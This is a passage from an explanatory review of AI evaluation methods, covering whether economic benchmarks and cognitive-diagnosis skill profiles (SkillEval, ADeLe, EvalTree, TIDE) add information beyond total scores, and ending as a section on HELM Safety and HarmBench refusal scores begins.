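For a typical economic benchmark in the study, with an R-squared of 0.808, reliability would have to be above 0.90. Benchmarks with many tasks could be that reliable in a pool as varied as this one, but checking would require repeated runs or scores on single tasks, and Zhu analysed only the published totals.

A reliable column would be most useful for models with unusual profiles. Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than the three factors predicted, more than three times the typical error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that scored well below their predictions. If these gaps appeared again in a second run, a buyer who relied on the other benchmarks would have underrated Grok and overrated the other two.

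*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that about two dimensions capture the main variation in the public scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which is enough to fill in many missing scores. But its method can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of scores doesn't closely match any other model's.

Even a reliable GDPval column might contain information that has no bearing on other economic work. A researcher could test whether the economic benchmarks share something the rest lack by hiding all four at once, which Zhu describes as the sharper test that the study did not run. Hiding Terminal-Bench Hard as well would be sensible because it is so similar to Terminal-Bench v2.1. The researcher would then predict each economic benchmark from the remaining seven and compare the errors. If AI models that beat their predictions on GDPval also tend to beat them on τ³-Banking,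 the two benchmarks share information that the academic ones don't contain, because independent noise wouldn't produce that pattern.

For a buyer, the most convincing evidence would come from outside the leaderboard. A researcher could collect independent ratings of how well many AI models do real professional work, then fit one regression that predicts the ratings from the overall index alone and another that adds the economic columns. If the second predicted the ratings better for AI models not used in the fitting, the economic columns would be useful to buyers choosing a model for such work.

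*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It introduces generated benchmarks for single occupations and checks whether they predict GDPval scores for the same occupations. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, and in most comparisons the occupation benchmarks did at least as well as general capability benchmarks. But the comparison covered only about ten AI models, and it compared benchmarks individually. An occupation benchmark can correlate with GDPval more strongly than any single general benchmark does and still add nothing to an index that combines the general ones. GDPval is also a benchmark, so predicting its scores well doesn't show how well an AI model will do a company's work.

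## Skill profiles estimated from labelled questions

A subject score or benchmark score counts each item under one heading. But many items require several skills, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. Cognitive diagnosis, a family of methods from educational testing, tries to infer this by comparing an examinee's answers on many items that need different combinations of skills. Researchers have begun using it on AI models because it can produce dozens of skill estimates from benchmarks designed to give a single total. Like any subscores, these estimates may be noisy or mostly repeat the total.

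### From skill labels to a profile

The first step is to list the skills and label each item with the ones it requires. The labels go into a table called a Q-matrix, which has a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, built a Q-matrix for 903 hard competition problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They grouped problems with similar wording and solutions, which gave 28 skills with at least ten problems each. One problem is to find the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. Its row in the final Q-matrix has a 1 for "range of functions" and "solve equations" and a 0 for the other 26 skills.

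The next step is to fit a statistical model in which success depends on the required skills. Liu and colleagues used a classic one called DINA, in which an examinee has either mastered a skill or not:

$$P_{ij} = c_j^{\,\eta_{ij}}\; g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

Here $\eta_{ij}$ is 1 if AI model $i$ has mastered every skill that item $j$ requires, and 0 otherwise. An AI model with all the required skills answers correctly with probability $c_j$, and any other AI model does so with probability $g_j$, for example by guessing. Fitting estimates the skills and probabilities that best explain the actual answers. An AI model's profile is the resulting list of skills it has mastered.

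Liu and colleagues applied this method to 2,765 AI models. Models credited with every skill a question required still answered the average question correctly only about half the time, which suggests that the labels miss much of what makes the questions hard. The researchers also tested the method on simulated data with 30 skills, 1,000 questions and known skill profiles. It classified about 98% of the individual skills correctly but got the whole profile right for only about 61% of the simulated models. With 2,000 questions, that figure rose to 94%. The simulated questions were slightly better than the real ones at separating models that had the required skills from those that didn't.

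Skill profiles depend on how the questions are labelled, and experts often disagree about the labels. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had AI models label a thermodynamics test with the misconceptions behind wrong answers. In an early version, the models flagged misconceptions about heat whenever the word "temperature" appeared. The paper compares sets of labels by how well each predicts students' answers, but treats a better fit as only one kind of evidence that the labels are right. This caution is justified because a label that only marks difficult items can also improve the fit.

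### One item through the neural version

The two largest tests of skill profiles below use a neural version of cognitive diagnosis that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*. It replaces yes-or-no mastery with an ability between 0 and 1 for each skill:

$$x_{ij} = \alpha_j\,(\theta_i - d_j)\odot q_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f(x_{ij})\big)$$

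$\theta_i$ lists the AI model's abilities, $d_j$ lists the item's difficulty in each skill, and $\alpha_j$ is the item's discrimination. $q_j$ is the item's row in the Q-matrix, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the entry for every skill the item doesn't require becomes 0. $f$ is a small neural network that combines the results into one number, and the sigmoid turns that number into a probability.

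The table works through the distance problem for an imaginary AI model, using three of the skills and a discrimination of 0.5.

| | Solve equations | Range of functions | Complex numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model's ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Item's difficulty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ability minus difficulty | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Required (Q-matrix) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result, times 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |

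A real network has hundreds of units. This simplified example instead multiplies each result by 10 and adds them up, which gives a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. If the ability in "range of functions" rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability 92%. A higher ability in complex numbers would not change the probability, because the item doesn't require complex numbers.

The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. Without this constraint, the network could learn a "skill" for which a high value meant weakness. The network can also learn how skills combine. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about trading books that requires tracking both events and objects. AI models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for those with only one. On an item about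 following instructions, one of the two labelled skills was enough.

The computer starts from random values, predicts each answer, and adjusts the abilities, difficulties and network weights to reduce its errors. Because it learns them together, an ability only has meaning relative to the difficulty of the items. If every AI model's geometry ability and every item's geometry difficulty rose by 0.1, no prediction would change. So a profile with 0.6 in algebra and 0.5 in geometry doesn't show that the AI model is better at algebra.

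### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the neural version to 41 AI models and three sets of mathematics items: 748 from MMLU, 1,351 from its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the 500 items of MATH500. An AI model proposed 45 abilities and organised them into groups. Experts reviewed all the abilities and groups, and reduced the number of abilities to 35. An AI model then labelled every item with abilities from the reduced list, but the experts spot-checked only 10% of the labels.

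The list has 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 thinking skills. Between 59% and 66% of the items in each set are labelled "synthesis and evaluation". None of the 2,599 items is labelled "procedure execution", which means carrying out computational steps accurately. It is hard to believe that no mathematics item requires this. "Procedure construction" has no items either, so the framework has no data for estimating two of its 35 abilities.

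To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues correlated the AI models' estimated scores on each ability with their accuracy on the items labelled with that ability. The correlation was above 0.7 in all three sets for nine abilities, and in at least two sets for 18. The abilities with weak or non-significant correlations had fewer than ten items.

This check compares the estimates with accuracy on the same items used to produce them. An AI model's estimated ability in polynomials, for example, is fitted partly to its answers to the polynomial items, so it should correlate with accuracy on those items even if that accuracy was partly luck. The estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items failed even this easy test, which is a clear reason to distrust them.

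A better check is to compare estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues could do this for only the 19 of 35 abilities that had more than ten items in every benchmark. Sixteen of the 19 also reach the 20 items that the rule of thumb for exam subscores recommends. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.66, and 14 of the 19 abilities had correlations above 0.5 for all three pairs of benchmarks.

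A general factor alone could produce these correlations. The pool runs from AI models with about half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, and the strong ones are probably better at nearly everything. If each estimate measured only overall mathematical strength, with a reliability of 0.66, geometry on one benchmark would correlate at about 0.66 with both geometry and algebra on another. Showing that the abilities are distinct would require matching abilities to correlate more strongly across benchmarks than different abilities do. Zhang and colleagues report only the correlations for matching abilities.

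They also tested whether the profiles predict which unseen items an AI model will get right. They hid 10% of each benchmark's items, estimated abilities from the rest, and calculated an AUC for each AI model. The AUC is the chance that a random item the AI model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than a random item it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC for each AI model was between 0.80 and 0.89. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86.

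The one-ability IRT model the researchers used for comparison had an AUC of exactly 0.5. It could not have done better, because they gave every unseen item the same difficulty and discrimination. With those settings, the IRT model predicts that any given AI model has the same probability of answering each unseen item correctly.

The version with 35 abilities also uses each item's labels, which can improve its predictions even if all AI models have the same strengths and weaknesses. For example, calculus items may be harder than arithmetic items for every model. A fairer baseline would predict each answer from the average accuracy of all models on items with similar labels. The profiles would be useful only to the extent that they predict answers better than this baseline.

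### SkillEval and its hundred skills

Arda and colleagues tested a larger system, SkillEval, on 3,811 AI models and 9,523 items. The items come from five benchmarks: MATH, BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and IFEval (following instructions).

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to name the skills each item requires, which produced 13,276 different phrases. They grouped similar phrases into 100 skills. They also replaced each item's learned difficulty and discrimination with estimates based on its wording, so that SkillEval can make predictions for new items.

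The skills have 139 items on average, but 36% have fewer than ten. One skill, judging the truthfulness of nested statements, has 1,880. Even with thousands of items, an automatically generated list of skills can leave a third of the skills in a profile with very little evidence.

Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 skill labels to see whether each item required the skill assigned to it. The majority accepted 83.6% of them. This supports most of the labels, but the annotators did not look for required skills that the labels had missed. The labels also depend on the input given to the AI model that assigns them. When the researchers included the reference solution for 2,470 items, the overlap between the old and new labels was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 between two runs without the solution. Another AI model compared the two sets of labels and did not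 favour either one overall.

### Agreement across runs is not reliability

Neural networks can give different results when training starts from different random values. Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times and correlated the AI models' abilities in each skill between runs. The average correlation was 0.96. For IRTNet, a neural version of IRT with hundreds of unnamed abilities, it was close to zero and reached at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the abilities to match. The fixed Q-matrix gives each SkillEval ability the same meaning in every run.

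All five runs used the same items, answers and labels, so the 0.96 is not a reliability in the sense used for exam scores. If a skill has three items and an AI model guesses all three correctly, every run will give the model a high ability in that skill. The runs will agree almost perfectly, even though three new items could give a very different result.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* (2026) makes a related distinction for a questionnaire given to 25 AI models. The correlations between repeated runs were at least 0.965, but its authors warn that this doesn't show that the same factors would appear in a new sample of models.

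*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether profiles repeat on different items. It measured how well 33 AI models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, using 1,500 MMLU items in six subject groups. Cacioli split the items into random halves. Overall scores from the two halves correlated at 0.87, but the six-subject profiles typically correlated at only 0.16. The results show that a reliable total can come with profiles that hardly repeat, although these profiles concern confidence, not accuracy, and many rest on few wrong answers.

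Arda and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind when they estimated profiles for 200 AI models that SkillEval had not been trained on. Ability estimates from 100 randomly chosen answers correlated at 0.45 with estimates from all 7,618 available answers. With 500 answers, the correlation was 0.57, and choosing the most informative items raised it to 0.66. Even these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the full set includes the answers used for the shorter estimates.

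SkillEval has an even higher correlation across runs, 0.99, when the researchers correlate all 100 abilities within a single AI model's profile. But this figure can partly reflect which abilities are hard or easy for all models. If organic chemistry is hard and word counts are easy for every AI model, every profile will be low in the first and high in the second, so even profiles of different models can correlate strongly. Arda and colleagues acknowledge that this can make such correlations high.

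Cacioli's data contain a shared pattern of this kind. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects in all 500 resamples of the items, even though the profiles of individual AI models were unreliable. To measure what is distinctive about one AI model, researchers can subtract each skill's average across models before comparing profiles, or compare models one skill at a time.

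### What remains after overall accuracy

SkillEval's estimated abilities correlate at 0.73 with accuracy in each skill on unseen items. This correlation is also calculated within each AI model's profile, so much of it could arise because some skills are hard for every model. In an appendix, Arda and colleagues report a stricter test that compares AI models one skill at a time. They check whether a model with a high estimated ability in a skill does better on unseen items for that skill than its other scores would suggest. Only 41 of the 100 skills had the ten unseen items this test required.

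The researchers repeated the test with item labels shuffled within each benchmark, to see how much correlation would remain if the labels meant nothing.

| Scores held constant | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The 0.35 correlation overstates the skill signal, because most of it remains when the labels are shuffled. That part probably comes from differences between benchmarks. An AI model that is unusually good at mathematics for its overall score will do well on any group of MATH items. With the five benchmark scores held constant, a correlation of 0.135 remains, equivalent to about 2% of the remaining variance. This signal is small, but the comparison with shuffled labels suggests that it is real.

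It nearly disappears when the 38 subtask scores are held constant. The benchmarks were already divided into these subtasks, and anyone can calculate the scores by counting right answers. Noise in the unseen items lowers all three correlations, but it can't explain the drop from 0.135 to 0.021. The 100 estimated abilities therefore added almost nothing to 38 simple subscores. AI models could still have distinct skills, since the subtasks may measure some.

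The profiles are more convincing as averages over many AI models. Arda and colleagues compared 81 AI models with their instruction-tuned versions. After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 100 skills differed significantly, and 11 of those were higher in the tuned versions. Most of the 11 involved following instructions. This fits Hardy and colleagues' earlier finding that IFEval has a factor of its own, though a plain IFEval score would also show the difference.

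Arda and colleagues also found that AI models rarely master some skills without mastering others. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had mastered dice rolls. When the researchers shuffled each skill's mastery labels across models, they found far fewer such links, so the pattern is not chance. But shuffling also removes the effect of any general ability, and a single ability would produce the same pattern if the dice items were harder.

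In the extreme case, skills form a strict order, and mastering any skill requires mastering all those below it. A list of 100 skills then has only 101 possible profiles, and the number of skills an AI model has mastered fully describes its profile. Von Davier and Haberman (2014) raised this concern about educational tests in a commentary whose title describes hierarchical diagnostic models "morphing into" one-dimensional ones.

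### Predicting answers and choosing an AI model

SkillEval predicted hidden answers to items it had seen in training with an AUC of 81.7 on a scale of 100. A two-parameter IRT model with only one ability reached 86.2. The IRT model learned a separate difficulty and discrimination for every item from the answers of thousands of AI models, while SkillEval estimated both from the item's wording, which is less precise. Because of this difference, the gap in AUC doesn't show that 100 skills are worse than one. The IRT model also can't make predictions for new items, since it needs answers to an item to learn its difficulty and discrimination.

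To isolate the value of the skills, researchers would need to give both versions the same information about the items, for example by running SkillEval with a single skill. Arda and colleagues varied the number of skills from 50 to 500 but didn't test a version with one skill. The AUC on new items stayed between 71.6 and 72.1 across that range, so a finer profile made almost no difference to these predictions.

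In an experiment with 200 new AI models, SkillEval started by giving every model the same average profile. Using that profile and none of the models' answers, it predicted which test items each model would get right with an AUC of 0.68. Estimating an individual profile from all 7,618 answers raised the AUC only to 0.69, so the answers added little to what the shared profile and the wording of the items already provided. The answers were more useful for predicting benchmark scores, where they cut the average error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

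Arda and colleagues also used the profiles for routing, or choosing an AI model for each question. For each of 1,905 unseen items, SkillEval picked whichever of the 3,811 AI models had the highest predicted chance of success. The chosen models answered correctly 65.7% of the time. Always using the AI model with the best training accuracy gave 61.6%, the top choice of the one-ability IRT model gave 61.1%, and IRTNet averaged 63.1% over three runs.

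This gain is useful in practice, but much of it may come from differences between whole benchmarks. The SkillEval router answered about 78 more items correctly than the AI model with the best training accuracy, and about 44 of those were in MATH, which supplied only 264 of the 1,905 items. That AI model scored only 37.5% on MATH, compared with 53.0% for the AI model that IRT ranked first.

Sending all MATH and GPQA items to IRT's top choice, and everything else to the AI model with the best training accuracy, would have scored about 64.1%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. This simple rule would have achieved more than half of SkillEval's gain using only two AI models and the name of the benchmark. However, the rule was chosen with hindsight, so a proper test would have to set it from the training items.

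Routing can also save money. In another experiment, SkillEval sent each question to the cheapest AI model whose predicted chance of success was above a set threshold. With an 80% threshold, it was nearly as accurate as the AI model with the best training accuracy, at 25% of that model's computing cost. With a 95% threshold, it was 3.7 points more accurate than that model, at 37% of the cost. Part of this saving doesn't require a skill profile, because a router that only identified easy questions could also send them to cheaper AI models.

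The researchers point out that on 723 items, at least one AI model with 13 billion parameters or fewer succeeded where the one with the best training accuracy failed. That is nearly all of the roughly 732 items it failed. With so many small AI models, though, at least one will often be right by luck, especially on multiple-choice items, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many of those successes a router could have predicted.

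A skill estimate should be most useful when it carries over to a different kind of item that requires the same skill. Arda and colleagues tested this by training SkillEval without any answers from MuSR or IFEval, then using it to route items from both to AI models. On MuSR, it scored 47.0%, about the same as the 46.7% from always using the AI model with the best training accuracy. On IFEval, it scored 41.0%, below the 43.7% from choosing at random and far below the 73.1% from always using that same model. Fourteen of the skills in IFEval had no training items, but 77% of IFEval items required only skills that SkillEval had estimated from other benchmarks.

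## Using skill profiles to predict, choose and train models

SkillEval's 100 skill estimates added almost nothing to simple subtask scores, but using them to choose AI models still raised accuracy by about four percentage points. A profile can therefore also be judged by comparing the results of the same decision made with and without it. Researchers have used profiles to predict which items an AI model will get right, to pick an AI model for each item, and to decide what to train an AI model on next. A useful profile should lead to better decisions than either the total score or randomly picked skills.

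### Predicting success from an item's demands

Most skill estimates depend on which other AI models are in the pool. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating each item on 18 fixed scales for what it demands. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example items for every level. For example, the classic puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth label gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for an item with four options.

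GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the items and then agreed on consensus ratings, which had correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with GPT-4o's ratings, depending on the scale. The resulting collection is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses this first version of ADeLe.

To measure an AI model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the items by their level on that scale. They keep only items on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to come from the demand they are studying. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve:

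$$P(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-\ell)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, and the ability $a$ is the level at which the AI model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items remained and the ability was 4.3. If $k$ were 1, the model would answer 79% of items correctly at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

This ability estimate is more stable than the AI model's overall accuracy, which was 62% on those items. If someone copied the level 5 items into the test 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its share correct at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability estimate. Testing another AI model wouldn't change the estimate either.

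The estimates are less reliable for abilities with few suitable test items, such as understanding other minds, which had only about 300. They are also less reliable for the strongest AI models, which have some abilities above level 5, where the curve is extrapolated. To extrapolate, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20 that pulls the curve towards zero, and give it half the total weight in the fit.

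They trained a random forest for each of 15 AI models to estimate that AI model's chance of success on an item from the item's 19 labels. They compared these forests with two methods that use the item's text: a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and a small AI model fine-tuned to predict success. The table's averages give more weight to the more accurate AI models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

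| Method | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand labels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Fine-tuned AI model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.075 |

On entirely new benchmarks, predictions from the demand labels still reached an AUC of 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, while the performance of both text methods dropped sharply. This is much better evidence of transfer than SkillEval's routing results. Once the labels exist, using them also takes little compute. Training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the AI model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

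Zhou and colleagues also considered the total score as a baseline, but like the one-ability baseline for the 35 mathematical abilities, it gives every item the same chance of success, so its AUC can only be 0.5. The random forests don't use the 18 estimated abilities. They learn how success depends on the labels, and much of that relationship may again be the same for every AI model.

The main comparison lacks a baseline that combines each AI model's total score with a single difficulty estimate for each item, derived from the labels. Zhou and colleagues did find that six of the labels predicted nearly as well as all 19, so prediction doesn't seem to need 18 separate abilities. Their results are good evidence that demand labels can predict which new items will be hard for an AI model, but they don't show how much the model's own skill profile adds to the prediction.

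### Choosing an AI model for each item

Difficulty that all AI models share doesn't help you choose between them. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether skill scores can help. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of the time. The three had nearly equal overall accuracy on 12 benchmarks, so their total scores gave almost no reason to prefer one.

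GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 items and named the skill used in each step. Other AI models checked a sample of these skills and judged 94% of them relevant. After the researchers merged near-duplicate names, 332 skills had at least 100 items each. Of the three models compared, Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two on items that involve computing molar mass, but 19% less accurate on items that involve applying constitutional law.

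The researchers then used these scores to route each item to one of three models. They calculated each model's accuracy on other items that needed the same skills, giving rarer skills more weight, and chose the model with the highest weighted accuracy. They compared this with always using one model and with choosing among the three at random. The table combines their results for the 12 benchmarks, weighted by number of items. The third row is a rough calculation from the published figures, and the researchers did not run that comparison.

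| Way of choosing | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the three | 68.0% |
| Best single AI model | 68.1% |
| Best AI model for each benchmark | 69.6% |
| Skill routing | 71.0% |

Skill routing gained 2.9 points over the best single AI model, but choosing a model for each item by its benchmark alone would have gained about half of that. Most of the rest came from MMLU-Pro, where skill routing scored 62.9% and the best single AI model scored 59.5%. MMLU-Pro already labels its items by subject, and the AI models differed most in law and science, so routing by subject is the obvious next comparison and might capture much of the remaining gain. Routing by benchmark could also have produced much of SkillEval's later gain.

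The method would also be awkward to use in practice. GPT-4o has to solve each item to identify the skills it requires, so the user pays for one full answer before the router chooses a model. Moayeri and colleagues present the routing as a proof of concept, and it is convincing as one, because skill scores from some items did help to choose an AI model for others.

### Why the weakest skill looks worse than it is

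In a skill profile with many noisy scores, the lowest score is usually low partly by bad luck. A developer will probably want to work on that score, but it would tend to rise on a retest even without the work.

Suppose an AI model is equally good at 50 skills, with a true accuracy of 70% in each, and a benchmark has 20 items per skill. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

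or about 10 percentage points. With 50 such scores, at least one will probably be far below 70%. The binomial distribution gives an average of 9.2 correct answers out of 20 for the lowest skill, or 46%. On 20 new items for that skill, the same AI model will average 70%. If the developer trained it in between, and the training did nothing, the skill would still seem to have improved by 24 points.

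| Skills chosen | Average score when chosen | Average on new items | Apparent gain without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 50, 20 items each | 46% | 70% | 24 points |
| Lowest five of 50, 20 items each | 52% | 70% | 18 points |
| Lowest of 50, 200 items each | 63% | 70% | 7 points |

Skills really do differ, so only part of a low score is luck. The formula that pulls a subscore toward the average gives a rough estimate of how much. Here it applies across the skills of one AI model, so the reliability is the share of the variance between its skill scores that comes from true differences. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across skills, about the same as the noise, the reliability is about 0.5. A skill that scores 40% when the average is 70% would then be expected to score about 55% on new items. For the same reason, the prospective teachers with a large gap between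 mathematics and science had a smaller gap on a second form.

The largest gap between AI models is inflated in the same way. If three equally good models each got 70% of items right, with unrelated errors, on 332 skills with 100 items each, the largest lead one model had over the average of the other two would be about 16 points by chance alone. In the study by Moayeri and colleagues, many skills had more than 100 items and the models probably shared many errors, so chance would produce smaller gaps. But the 18% and 19% differences were among the most extreme of hundreds, so some of each is probably luck. The routing result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers left each item out when they calculated the scores used to route it.

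To avoid mistaking luck for improvement, a developer can use one set of items to identify the weakest skills and another to measure accuracy before and after training. That shows whether the training worked. To test whether choosing the weakest skills was worthwhile, the developer also has to train a second copy of the AI model on the same amount of data for skills picked at random.

### Training on the weaknesses

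*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a list of weaknesses helps developers choose training data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe the skill that each benchmark item requires. A program then grouped items with similar descriptions and split each group into narrower ones, producing a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom. The researchers counted a group as a weakness only if the AI model's accuracy was significantly below a threshold on the group and also below it on all the group's larger subgroups.

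This involves a significance test at many points in the tree, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the weaknesses may be due to chance. But they also checked the weaknesses on new items. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 48.7% overall on 1,000 test items from MATH, and between 17% and 47% on test items for five of its listed weaknesses. So most of these weaknesses were real, although the score of 47% was only about 2 points below the overall score.

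For the training experiment, the researchers used this AI model on MATH and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming. They found nine weaknesses in the first model from 4,000 items and five in the second from 600. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 128 training questions with answers for each model. Each question targeted a weakness picked at random from the list. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its questions, repeated this with five random seeds, and measured accuracy on the full test set.

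Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH and from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000. A rebound from unlucky low scores on the chosen skills can't explain these gains, because the test sets were separate and covered the whole benchmark. The standard errors, about 0.3 points, account for variation between training runs but not for chance in which 1,000 or 400 items were in the test.

The experiment had three kinds of comparison:

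- **A general description.** GPT-4o-mini wrote the same number of questions from one description of the whole benchmark, which is roughly what a developer who knew only the total could do. On MATH, this produced a gain of about 1.5 points instead of 3.7.
- **Other lists of weaknesses.** Two earlier methods supplied the same number of weaknesses, and training on these helped less.
- **Real questions.** The researchers drew questions at random from the items used to find the weaknesses. Training on these did slightly worse than training on the targeted questions.

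Zeng and colleagues didn't test random skills from the same tree, so it isn't clear that choosing the weakest ones caused the improvement. Any list of nine specific skills may lead GPT-4o-mini to write more varied or more precise questions than one broad description does. The real questions are the closest substitute for a random choice of skills, and training on the targeted questions worked only slightly better. Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because real questions resemble the test more closely than generated ones do. The targeted questions did better despite that disadvantage, which speaks well of them as training data, but the difference between real and generated questions also means the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing weak skills.

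It's also unclear whether the developer needs a profile of this particular model. Zeng and colleagues define a weakness as low accuracy, and some topics in MATH are hard for nearly every model. If the benefit comes from training on hard topics, a general list of them would work just as well. Researchers could check this by training a model on another model's weaknesses, where the two have similar total scores.

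The results also depend on how the tree is built. When the items were grouped differently, accuracy after training was about the same on MATH (52.9%) but only 33.4% on DS-1000, a gain of 4.2 points instead of 7.7.

### Trees built from AI models' answers

EvalTree groups items by the descriptions of their skills, even if AI models do equally well on all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the AI models' answers to decide how to group the items. At each branch of the tree, GPT-5.2 reads the items and their reference answers and proposes ten ways to sort them, for example by topic or by number of reasoning steps. The program then gives each proposal $\pi$ a score:

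$$G(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{IntraGain}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{InterGain}(\pi)$$

IntraGain is high if each model's results become more consistent within the new groups, for example nearly all right in one and nearly all wrong in another. InterGain is high if the models' average scores are further apart within the groups than before the split. The program also penalises very uneven splits and keeps the proposal with the best final score.

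Chen and colleagues tested five AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four benchmarks. They took 3,000 items from each benchmark, used half to build the tree and find weak groups, and kept the other half for testing. The weak groups ranked similarly by severity in both halves, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. In the test half, every model was less accurate on the selected weak groups than overall on every benchmark, by 1.4 to 12.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 19.7 to 32.6 points on BBH. These differences are free of the selection effect because the test items weren't used to find the groups.

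As a control, the researchers also had the program pick one of GPT-5.2's proposals at random at each branch. The average drop in the weak groups was then only 1.5 points, down from 13.6, so using the AI models' answers made the method much better at finding hard items. The rank correlation barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Since random choices among sensible topics also produce a stable order of weaknesses, that stability is poor evidence for this way of building the tree.

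They also ran EvalTree on the same items and found that its order of weaknesses often failed to repeat. But they ranked the weaknesses by the order in which EvalTree extracts them from the tree, which isn't an order of severity, so the low correlations don't show that the weaknesses themselves were unreliable.

TIDE's most striking results are differences between AI models with similar totals. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart overall but 19.1 points apart on reasoning about anatomical structures (61.9% and 81.0%). Splitting a benchmark always produces at least one gap as large as the overall one, because the overall gap is an average of the gaps in the groups. The anatomy scores would fit 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, in which case the largest gap in the comparison was a difference of four answers, though a larger group could give the same percentages.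 Similarly, GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points below GPT-5.2 on calculations with large numbers, which matches a difference of seven answers out of 17. A buyer should see both gaps repeated on new items before relying on them.

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues built a tree from MMLU and used it to sort items from MMLU-Pro, then did the reverse. All five AI models did worse on the weak groups than on the new benchmark as a whole, by 1.6 to 7.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.2 to 11.7 points on MMLU. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because many of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU.

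The transfer could also occur because some topics are hard for every AI model. Ruling that out would require subtracting each group's average across AI models, as with SkillEval's profiles. Chen and colleagues have not yet used the trees to route items or choose training data, so there is no direct evidence that TIDE's profiles lead to better decisions than the total score.

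## Refusal scores in HarmBench and seven other safety benchmarks

The skill profiles described so far mostly repeated what simpler scores already showed. In safety benchmarks, the total may be a bigger problem than the subscores, because it often averages behaviours that don't rise and fall together.

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, is a good example. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines the leaderboard's total as the plain average of five benchmark scores. One benchmark tests for social bias with multiple-choice items. The other four send the AI model open-ended requests, and two other AI models judge the responses. The table is based on scores for six AI models from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

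| AI model | Total | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
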